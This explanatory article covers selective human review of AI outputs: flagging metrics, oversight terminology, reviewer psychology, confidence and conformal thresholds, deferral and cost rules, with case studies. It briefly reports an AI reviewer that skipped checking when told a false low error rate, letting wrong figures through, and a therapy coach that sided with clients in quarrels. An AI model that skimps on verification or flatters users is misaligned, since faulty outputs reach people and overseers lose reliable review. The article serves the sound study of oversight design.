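# Flagging AI outputs for human review: from checking everything to checking what the system marks as unusual

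## What changes when only flagged outputs reach a person

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, rate applications or operate software often have a person check the results before they take effect. The person may check every output, or only those that software flags as unusual or doubtful. A flag marks an output, or part of one, that a reviewer should look at again. Software can flag an output because it has a low confidence score, for example, or because it breaks a rule.

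In an invented example, a clerk in an insurance office receives 400 AI-drafted letters a day and must approve each one before it is sent. Over an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds per letter. Twenty of the 400 contain a serious mistake, such as a wrong sum or a deadline that has already passed. The other 380 need no correction, so after a few weeks she has approved several thousand sound letters.

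Then the office installs software that flags 80 drafts a day and holds them for the clerk. The remaining 320 go straight to the customers. The clerk now has six minutes for each draft, enough to check it against the customer's file. Sixteen of the twenty faulty letters are among the 80, and the other four go out unread. One in five of the drafts she reads is now faulty, up from one in twenty.

Flag recall is the share of all errors that the software flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Flag precision is the share of flags that point to a real error, here 16 of 80, or 20%. Both measure only the software, not what the clerk does with a flagged letter.

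### In, at and on the loop

The clerk's first job, in which a person must approve each AI output or action before it takes effect, is usually called human-in-the-loop. Human-on-the-loop means that the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The clerk's second job, in which a person reviews only the outputs that a system selects, can be called human-at-the-loop, but this label is rare and no standard defines it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a similar phrase, "a human at the end of the loop", for a different arrangement that involves no flags. The machine does its part of the work and a person then finishes it, as when a route planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.

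*Let Me Take Over* notes that the word "loop" may come from control theory, where a system keeps measuring and adjusting itself towards a desired state. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point to an early drawing of such a loop in work by Sheridan and others on remotely operated machines. Sensors send information one way, a controller sends instructions back to the moving parts, and an extension of the circuit lets a human take part. An insurance letter has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish two everyday senses of "in the loop". A person kept in the loop by a friend receives information and normally doesn't have to act, whereas a person in a control loop is there to act. A manager who hears that there is "a human in the loop" may expect someone who acts but get someone who only receives information.

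European policy documents distinguish types of human oversight by how much of the system's work people review. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, follows the EU's expert group on AI in saying that people "in" the loop take part in every decision, while people "on" the loop monitor the system's overall operation. Selective review fits neither definition, and papers classify it differently. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a classifier with two cut-offs, which accepts cases above the upper one, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the ambiguous cases in between to reviewers. They call this human-in-the-loop. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* classifies escalation by "uncertainty or exception criteria" as human-on-the-loop.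 So does *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), where the person on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in only for exceptions.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why the meanings of "in the loop" and "on the loop" shift. They replace the spatial metaphor with a causal distinction. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an output without her contribution. She is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces outputs by default and she can prevent or change them. At level 5 of an older automation scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion. Baum and Laux treat this step, one of several on the scale, as the change from gate to switch.

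Read literally, neither of Baum and Laux's definitions fits the clerk's second job. She is more than a switch, because 80 letters wait until she acts, but she is not a gate for the whole process, because 320 letters leave without her. Baum and Laux note that the category depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Their example is a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes but chooses its route alone. If the boundary is drawn around the flagged letters, the clerk is in the loop. For the unflagged letters, she is on the loop if she can still recall one in time, and otherwise out of it.

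Designers have to decide what happens to a flagged output if the reviewer does nothing. An office could hold a flagged letter until the clerk decides, or send it after an hour unless she objects. Both designs flag the same letters, but if the clerk is too busy to look within the hour, the second sends the letter unreviewed. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, describes a similar split in an example where one person remotely oversees a fleet of automated vehicles without watching them continuously. The vehicles escalate critical situations to her but make the decisions that cannot wait. She does other work in between, so each request interrupts her, and without context she would spend the first minutes of her review gathering it. The seminar's participants wanted the vehicle to supply its location, the reason for the request and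 possible courses of action before she takes over.

### Nominal and meaningful review

A review is nominal if it takes place on record but has little chance of changing the result. A meaningful review needs someone who has the information, time, skill and authority to change the result, and who sometimes does. Courts and regulators have their own legal tests for meaningful review, which became important when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts.

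Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the conditions down further. The reviewer must have the relevant cues in time, notice them and read them correctly. She then needs the permission, expertise and willingness to act, and acting must not take more effort or time than the organisation tolerates. In the insurance office, a clerk who sees only the finished letter cannot tell that a sum is wrong, because the right sum is in a file she has not opened. If she can see the file but must ask a supervisor before changing a letter, she will change fewer letters. Gaube and colleagues also list incentives as an obstacle, since a productivity target that rewards quick acceptance works against review even when all the other conditions are met.

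Selective flagging provides time, which is one of these conditions, but it does nothing to provide the others. If an office uses the saved hours to cut the clerk's post, it doesn't gain the time either.

Baum and Laux distinguish a reviewer who could reach the same judgment independently from one whose judgment depends on how the system presents the case. If the clerk checks the draft against a summary that the same AI wrote, an error in the summary will make the faulty letter look right. Independent access to the facts helps a reviewer catch errors more than extra time with the output does.

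Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is in the loop but provides no oversight. Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, made a similar point to TechTarget in *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. He said companies use the phrase "human in the loop" the way they say "sign this form", when nobody reads the form. He wants a named person who can stop a process without penalty. This is one consultant's impression, with no count of companies behind it, but the penalty matters in any office where clerks are blamed for holding a letter and nobody in particular is blamed for a faulty one.

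Stronger evidence that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions comes from a survey by Vaccaro and others, reported by Wilson and colleagues. Across more than a hundred studies, combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They lost performance on decision tasks but gained on tasks that involved creating something. They also lost performance when the AI was the stronger party, and gained when it was not. If that pattern holds here, a better drafting system could make the clerk's contribution smaller or even negative, since she will overrule correct drafts as well as faulty ones. But the survey averages over many ways of combining people and machines, so it does not settle what effect a well-chosen queue of flagged cases would have.

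A nominal review also shifts blame to the reviewer, such as the clerk whose name is on the letter. Chiodo and colleagues cite Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs accountability when an automated system fails. Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

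An organisation can tell the two kinds of review apart partly from its records. *GAZE* (2025) describes a system that prepares video recordings for human annotators and shows reviewers the flagged items in order of priority. Reviewers accept, adjust or override the suggested action, and the software logs who made each decision, when and why, along with the item's state before and after. A manager can use such a log to see how long each item took and how often reviewers overrode the suggestion. If the clerk spends four seconds on a letter that takes a minute to read, her review is nominal. An approval rate near 100% is harder to interpret, because the drafts may be good or she may have stopped reading them.

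### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer with time, skill and authority misses rare errors. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, mostly with tasks simpler than reading a letter.

Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) grew out of concern about radar operators who overlooked signals late in a watch. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps, and had to press a key whenever it made an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in every half-hour after that, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Gaube and colleagues include long stretches of passive monitoring among the tasks people are poorly suited to. The finding applies most directly to human-on-the-loop arrangements, where the monitor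 has nothing to do until something goes wrong. The clerk, by contrast, handles every draft, but clicking the same button 400 times may not keep her much more alert than watching a dial.

Rarity itself makes people miss more of what they are looking for, apart from any effect of fatigue. The standard example is airport security, where screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost none contains a weapon. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background and varied only how often a tool was there. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the prevalence effect, and it occurs because people who rarely find anything give up the search sooner and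 become more willing to answer that nothing is there. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses happened because volunteers had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses in their task disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, a correction button did not always help. The remedy is still easy enough for an office to try, by holding each approved letter for a minute so the clerk can call it back.

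Flagging raises the prevalence of errors among flagged outputs and lowers it among the rest. In the insurance office, 5% of all drafts are faulty, compared with 20% of the flagged letters the clerk opens and about 1.3% (4 in 320) of the unflagged ones. These experiments did not test whether reading letters resembles searching images. If it does, the clerk should become better at catching faults in the flagged letters, and anyone who spot-checks the unflagged ones will find faults harder to catch than in the original 400.

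Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or its lack of an alert, over other evidence. The consultancy BCG says, without offering measurements, that people who check generated text develop this bias when they find no errors in the first outputs, come to trust the system, and begin to check only superficially. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft task and had to respond to events on a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced the events and was usually right. On the few occasions when the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges plainly showed, students with the aid missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students without it. Both groups could see the gauges equally well, so the difference came from treating the lack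 of an announcement as evidence that nothing had happened. A reviewer can treat a missing flag the same way, even with the whole output in front of her.

Too many flags cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of the warnings that prescribing software shows to doctors and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. An override is often correct, because the doctor already knows of the interaction or the warning does not apply to the patient. But a doctor who often dismisses warnings correctly can get into the habit of dismissing them.

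Airports can measure all this during ordinary work with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a knife, gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the threat or misses it, the software reveals that the image was artificial. The operator knows which bags had a planted threat, so it can calculate each screener's detection rate, which it couldn't do from real threats because they are far too rare. The planted images also make targets more common and give screeners immediate feedback, which they hardly ever get otherwise.

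An insurance office could plant errors in the same way, by altering a sum in some drafts and intercepting any that the clerk approves. This would resolve the ambiguity of the approval rate, because a clerk who approves 99% of all drafts but catches nine in ten planted errors is reading them. If the office plants an error before the flagging step, it learns both whether the software flags the error and whether the clerk stops it. An error placed directly among the flagged letters tests only the clerk. A crude false sum may be easier to spot than the AI's real mistakes, in which case the measured catch rate will be too high.

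*GAZE* has a second reviewer recheck a fixed share of the items that the first one accepted, without knowing the first decision. Comparing the two decisions shows how far reviewers agree. Because the sample includes only items that the system had already sent to a reviewer, it reveals little about errors in video that the system never flagged. Finding those errors requires a separate sample of unflagged video.

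### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of all errors, flagged or not, that someone stops by the end of the process. It follows from three numbers. Let r be the flag recall, d1 the chance that the reviewer catches an error that carries a flag, and d2 the chance that anyone catches an error that does not. A share r of the errors meets the first chance and the remaining 1 − r meets the second, so

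catch rate = r × d1 + (1 − r) × d2

In the insurance office, r is 0.8. Suppose the clerk, with six minutes a letter, catches 80% of the flagged errors. Unflagged letters may bypass her, but d2 is still 0.1 if a colleague checks one in eight of them before dispatch and catches 80% of the errors in that sample. The overall catch rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the office catches about thirteen of the twenty faulty letters.

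With weaker software that flags only half the errors, the same clerk and colleague catch 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, or 45%, of the errors. A careful reviewer who read all 400 letters and caught half the errors would do slightly better. With d1 and d2 unchanged, the flags need a recall of about 57% to match that. But even the weaker software is a large improvement over a clerk who approves letters without looking and catches one error in ten. Much of the disagreement about selective review comes from whether people compare it with the careful reviewer or the inattentive clerk.

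In another common design, the reviewer still sees everything, and the flags appear as highlights or warnings. Here d2, the share of unflagged errors she catches, depends on how carefully she checks the unmarked parts. If she had kept catching half of the unflagged errors, the weaker software would have raised the total share caught to 65%. But flags can lower d2, as the silent aid did in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. If d2 falls below 0.2, the office catches fewer errors with the flags than without them, even though each flagged error gets more attention.

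| Arrangement | r | d1 | d2 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything, no flags | 0 | – | 0.5 | 50% |
| Good flags | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 66% |
| Weak flags | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Weak flags, reviewer equally careful with the rest | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 65% |
| Very many flags, tired reviewer | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 57.5% |

The last row shows why an office cannot simply turn up the sensitivity. Software that flags three letters in five may reach a recall of 95%, but the clerk then has 240 letters a day, with two minutes for each, and most of the flags are false alarms. If d1 drops to 0.6, the total falls below the total for the good flags. Muric and Minton find diminishing returns from extra review in their simulations, and in some regions of their results, sending more cases to people brings very little benefit. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*,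 a literature review of 2026, also favours selective oversight over continuous manual checking, but does not settle when a case should go to a person or which cases should come first.

The formula counts a misspelt street and a wrongly refused claim as equal errors, and it ignores correct letters that the clerk spoils. An office that cares about wrongly refused claims will want flags on refusal letters, even when the software is confident. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* reports such a practice among people who set up automated loops for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Human approval appears in 36% of the loops it examined, concentrated on actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect live systems.

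## How a system chooses which outputs to flag

Flagging software cannot detect errors directly, so it picks out likely ones by measuring something else, such as how much a letter differs from earlier letters or what probability the AI gave its own wording. With any such measure, the software misses some errors and flags some correct outputs.

### Unusual and wrong

An output is unusual if it differs from most past outputs, and wrong if it doesn't match the facts. The insurance office sees outputs that are only unusual, only wrong, both, or neither.

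| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A $480 payment for a cracked windscreen | The usual 30-day deadline, in a letter to a customer whose policy allows 60 |
| Unusual | A $480,000 payment for a warehouse that burned down | A $48,000 payment for a cracked windscreen, with two zeros too many |

Flagging unusual letters stops the $48,000 payment. It also stops the warehouse payment, which is a false alarm. It lets the wrong deadline through because hundreds of correct letters contain the same sentence.

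*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) addresses two related problems, detecting a classifier's errors and detecting out-of-distribution examples (those unlike the training data). In the paper's tests, the highest probability the classifier assigned to any class tended to be lower for both kinds of example than for those it classified correctly, so this one score helped somewhat in detecting both.

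A score based on uncertainty misses errors that a model makes confidently. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that language models gave even though they had the relevant knowledge. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. They also gave many correct answers with low certainty, so a reviewer who receives only the uncertain answers will read many correct ones and never see some of the false ones.

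### Fixed rules and outliers

A fixed rule is a condition that someone writes in advance. The office's software might flag a letter if the payment exceeds $10,000, if the letter refuses a claim, or if the total differs from the sum of the items. Rules cost little to run, and the clerk can see at once why the software flagged a letter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites an American state that planned to double-check some food-aid cases before payment. The state projected from past records that using three simple rules to select cases would cut its payment error rate by about 25%.

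But a rule finds only the faults its author foresaw. None of the office's three conditions catches the wrong deadline. Rules also go out of date. As repair costs rise, more ordinary payments exceed $10,000 each year.

Outlier detection replaces the written condition with a distance from past outputs. The software turns each past letter into numbers, such as the payment and the length, and works out the average and the spread of each. For a single number, the distance of a new letter is

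z = |x − average| ÷ standard deviation

If windscreen payments average $500 with a standard deviation of $100, a payment of $650 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and a payment of $48,000 is 475 above. An office that flags everything more than 3 standard deviations above the average would flag only the second. The Mahalanobis distance extends this measure to several numbers and accounts for quantities that rise and fall together. For text and images, designers usually measure the distance between the representations that a neural network computes from them.

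The result depends on the comparison group. The warehouse payment is an extreme outlier among all payments but ordinary among commercial fire claims. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that distances between representations show whether an input's representation is atypical, not whether the input comes from a new source. A network can give a new kind of input a familiar representation, and the best distance measure depends on outliers that the designer has not yet seen.

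### Confidence thresholds

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of answer i = exp(score i) ÷ sum of exp(score j) over all answers j

The software uses the largest probability as the confidence and flags the output if that probability falls below a threshold. For generated text, designers can use the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced.

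Researchers call this selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing errors against rejected cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers by itself, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every error counts as one.

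The office's software passes 320 of 400 letters without a flag, and 4 of those are faulty. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 4 ÷ 320, or 1.25%. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 160 letters and leaves 2 faulty ones among the other 240. Coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 0.83%. The clerk could now catch two more faulty letters, but has twice as many to read and half the time for each.

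*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines both measures in one score. With C correct answers, E errors, N questions in all and a required accuracy τ,

utility = ((1 − τ) × C − τ × E) ÷ N

If the office requires 99% accuracy, one faulty letter cancels out the value of 99 sound ones. The original threshold then has negative utility, because only 98.75% of its unflagged letters are sound. The stricter threshold still has positive utility.

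Flagging outputs by confidence works only if confidence tracks correctness. Letters with 95% confidence should be correct 95% of the time. If only 80% are, the office will let through far more faulty letters than it intended. Even if confidence is well calibrated, about 5% of the letters with 95% confidence will be faulty.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models choose words partly at random, so the software can generate the same letter several times and compare the results. If six of ten drafts give the customer 60 days and four give 30, the agreement is 0.6, and the office might flag anything under 0.8. When drafts differ in wording, the software first groups them by meaning. It can then compute the semantic entropy, −Σ p × ln p, where p is the share of drafts in each group. The entropy is zero when all drafts mean the same thing and about 0.67 for the six-to-four split.

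The method detects errors that vary from one draft to the next, but misses mistakes that the model makes every time. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one group of errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten resamplings. The study also tested how well agreement separates right from wrong among answers that the model gave with at least 95% probability. Agreement had an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, of 0.535 on one model and 0.516 on another, where guessing scores 0.5. A measure of how the model spread its remaining probability over other words did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but still often ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already described hallucinations with both high probability and low semantic entropy.

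### Conformal methods and their guarantees

An office that sets its threshold at 95% confidence doesn't know what error rate it will get. Conformal methods and related techniques choose the threshold from data and provide a statistical guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple procedure. The office starts with a calibration set of past letters that someone has already marked as right or wrong. For each possible threshold, it measures the error rate among the letters that would pass and computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate. It then picks the threshold that passes the most letters while keeping the bound within the target error rate.

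Suppose 600 calibration letters pass at some threshold and 3 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but with so few errors the true rate could be as high as about 1.3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% bound), so the threshold meets a target of 2% but not one of 1%. An office that tries fifty thresholds and keeps the best may have picked one that did well by chance, so the calculation has to allow for the search. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this problem as separate from the quality of the confidence scores.

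Other conformal methods guarantee different things. The classic version produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and the office could flag any letter whose set has more than one answer. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* reviews methods for language models, including one that keeps sampling until its set probably contains at least one acceptable response and another that makes a statement less specific until the evidence supports it. A buyer who hears "95% guaranteed" needs to know which of these guarantees the figure refers to.

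The guarantees usually assume that new letters resemble the calibration letters, so they may not hold after a change in policy terms. They also hold only on average, so an office could meet a 2% target overall while 10% of its flood letters are wrong. Calibrating each group separately is meant to prevent this.

### Learning to defer

A low confidence score shows that the AI may be wrong, but not that the clerk would do better. Learning to defer includes her accuracy in the decision. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard form. A classifier h predicts an answer for case x, and a second component r decides whether to keep the case (r = 0) or hand it to a person (r = 1), whose answer is m. Training tries to minimise the average of

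(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) is wrong] + r(x) × [m is wrong]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The best policy hands over a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer.

Comparing the AI's chance of being right with the clerk's can reverse the choice that a confidence threshold would make. On a complicated flood claim, the AI may have a 60% chance of being right and the clerk 50%, so the case stays with the AI. On a routine claim where the AI has a 95% chance and the clerk 99%, the case goes to the clerk if the system ignores the time she would spend on it.

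The method fails when the person's accuracy changes after training. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A system trained on early-morning readings would send them too many cases later in the morning. To correct for this, Mou and colleagues feed the person's recent record of right and wrong answers into r. This beat the standard method on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. A working system would have this record only for the cases it handed to the person, and only after someone verified the answers.

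*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) argues that assigning each case to either a person or a machine loses information. In its example, the person and the machine have different pieces of evidence and each is right half the time alone, so accuracy is one half however the cases are divided. A predictor that combines both pieces does better. A clerk who compares a draft with the customer's file can combine evidence in this way, provided she doesn't simply defer to the draft. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that evaluations of a routing policy should include the outcome of human review, since even well-chosen cases gain little from a nominal review.

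### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer finds and fixes the error, L the loss if the error gets out, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the office pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average. Review is cheaper when p × L exceeds c + p × (1 − d) × L, which simplifies to

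flag when p × d × L > c

If the clerk's six minutes cost $2, an error costs $200 and she fixes 80% of the errors she reads, the office should flag every letter with a chance of error above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 200) = 1.25%. A confidence cut-off of 90% is too loose, because it passes letters with a 9% chance of error, about seven times that threshold. An office may also want to check the warehouse payment, because with $480,000 at stake, even a very small chance of error justifies six minutes of review.

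Reviewers sometimes spoil correct outputs. If the clerk does this to a share s of the sound letters she reads, and each spoiled letter also costs L, the rule becomes

flag when p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × s × L

With s at 1%, the break-even fault rate rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%. Of the unflagged letters, 1.25% are faulty, so reviewing them all would break even under the simple rule but lose money once the office counts the letters she spoils.

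The rule assumes that the office can buy as much review as it wants at $2 a letter. If the clerk can read only 80 letters, the office should rank them by p × d × L ÷ c and start at the top. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula for review value: risk times fixability times impact, divided by cost. They built 720 answers from financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and set a limit of 144 reviews. Whether they ranked by risk alone or by review value, almost all the answers selected for review were wrong. But the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the evidence at hand, compared with 102 for the review-value ranking.

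The review-value ranking also left more of the severe errors unread, because those were harder to fix. No human reviewers took part, and Park and colleagues assigned the fixability of each error type themselves. Their measure does not count withholding an answer as a benefit. But a clerk can hold back a letter she cannot correct, so for her d should include the errors she can stop as well as those she can correct.

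In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) extends the calculation to how long a reviewer should check. He assumes that the chance of finding an existing fault within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V ÷ κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Checking then saves time overall only if the error rate exceeds κ divided by the extra time an escaped fault takes compared with a repair. If a fault takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, this threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. Above it, a reviewer who chooses the best checking time lets faults through in 0.85% of drafts, whatever the AI's error rate, because she checks less as the AI improves. A better AI then saves time without reducing the number of escaped faults. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and in Lijo's simulations with other curves the rate of escaped faults drifts.

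### A second model as critic

A second model can read an output, compare it with the source and list the faults it finds, as AI judges do for people who edit generated advertisements. In the cheapest version, a model checks its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with the small model Qwen-7B. On a set of science questions, the error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% with the self-check and 36.9% with a score based on average word probabilities. The self-check helped less on questions that invite common misconceptions, where a model that gives a wrong answer is likely to approve it again. The error rate there was 39.5% with the self-check, 44.4% with the average-probability score and 37.5% with another probability score.

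Separate AI reviewers also miss concerns that people raise. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a software project. They collected 1,912 validated concerns that people had raised about 446 proposed changes, then ran three AI reviewers on the same changes with access to the full project. OpenCode found 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%, and the three together found 6.9%.

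The largest group of human concerns was about something missing from the file, and the best reviewer recovered 27 of these 648. None of the three reviewers recovered any of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. In one case, OpenCode praised the file's description of a folder structure that included a nonexistent folder. The reviewers did slightly better on commands that would not run and outdated facts, which they could check against the project.

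Yang and colleagues counted only concerns that matched a human comment and gave no credit for other valid ones, so these figures don't mean that AI reviewers miss 96% of all faults. A second human reviewer would also fail to repeat many of the first one's comments. AI reviewers have done far better on ordinary code, where single tools recovered 20–32% in one benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite. The gaps still matter for flagging, because a critic that mainly checks what is on the page will rarely flag a letter for an omission unless it has a list of what the letter must contain.

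Lijo's experiment shows that a critic's effort can depend on what its operator tells it. The critic, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs that each had nine figures from company filings. Some briefs contained one planted error. The critic could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. This is the cost rule with d equal to 1.

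The reviewer mostly did this arithmetic when told the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer looked nothing up in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, in all of them. The reviewer rarely checked only part of a brief.

Lijo then told the reviewer model that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

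This small study, run by an independent researcher with help from Claude, tested one model with its costs written into the prompt. Even so, an operator who tells an AI reviewer that the drafts are nearly always right may cause it to skip most of the checking.

### Random samples of everything else

A random sample of the unflagged outputs lets an office estimate its flag recall. Suppose that over ten days the clerk finds 128 faulty letters among the flagged ones, and the colleague who reads one in eight of the rest finds 4 in his sample of 400. That suggests about 32 faulty letters among all the unflagged ones, so the estimated flag recall is 128 ÷ (128 + 32), or 80%. Each reader misses a fifth of the faults in the letters they read, but this doesn't change the estimate as long as both miss the same share.

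The estimate rests on only four finds, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 94%. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule to the decision to stop reviewing altogether. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, an office must audit about 3 ÷ q outputs and find no errors. For the break-even rate of 1.25%, that is about 240 letters with no errors.

### Oversight of 350,000 coaching conversations

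Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe a working system that combines several of these methods. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months. Scult and colleagues call the oversight human-on-the-loop, but clinicians use automated scores to choose most of what they read, so that part is human-at-the-loop.

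The first layer is preventive design. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid diagnosis, medication advice and crisis intervention. Before release, the company tests each version on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking too much of his medication. A separate language model scores the results, and the company compares a sample of its scores with human ratings.

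In the second layer, another model checks each client message while the coach writes its reply, looking for signs such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence at home. For milder concerns, the system asks the client about safety and offers resources. For serious ones, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. If the model misses a sign, no person hears of it in time.

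In the third layer, a model scores every completed conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety, and clinicians review a subset. Safety events come first, low-scoring and unusually long conversations are more likely to be selected, and a random sample of unflagged conversations serves as a baseline. The review comes too late to affect those conversations, but it has led to changes in the system. Clinicians noticed that the safety model sent people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach sided with clients in their quarrels with other people, so the company shortened the conversation history available to the model.

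Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The scores are therefore informative, but this ratio alone doesn't show what share of the poor conversations the system flagged. With a fourfold ratio, the system would have found only about 31% of them if it flagged one conversation in ten, and 80% if it flagged half. Scult and colleagues report neither the share flagged nor the number of conversations that clinicians read. They also give no miss rate for the safety model, where a miss could do the most harm. They say that later evaluation confirmed both adjustments, but they give no figures.

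The article does report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but a model made that judgment, and there was no comparison group. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research. The article is a useful account of how to build such a system, but weak evidence of how many problems the system catches.

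### How two assumptions shape a forecast

Organisations often have to decide on a flagging system before anyone has measured its recall. Chohlas-Wood's simulation shows how much the decision then depends on assumptions. It covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. Using federal audit records for 2024, Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews that correct mistakes before payment in the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) whose error rates started at or above 6%.

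In one design, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In another, a language model reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies. In a combined design, reviewers check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases without flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags mark real errors, and that a reviewer corrects 80% of those errors. An ordinary search of one part of a case takes twice as long as checking a flag and succeeds half the time.

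Under these assumptions, risk ranking alone brings 25 of the 27 jurisdictions below 6%, AI flags alone bring 19, and the combined design brings 26. Where risk ranking and the combined design both succeed, risk ranking typically takes about seven times as much review time. Chohlas-Wood then changed one assumption at a time.

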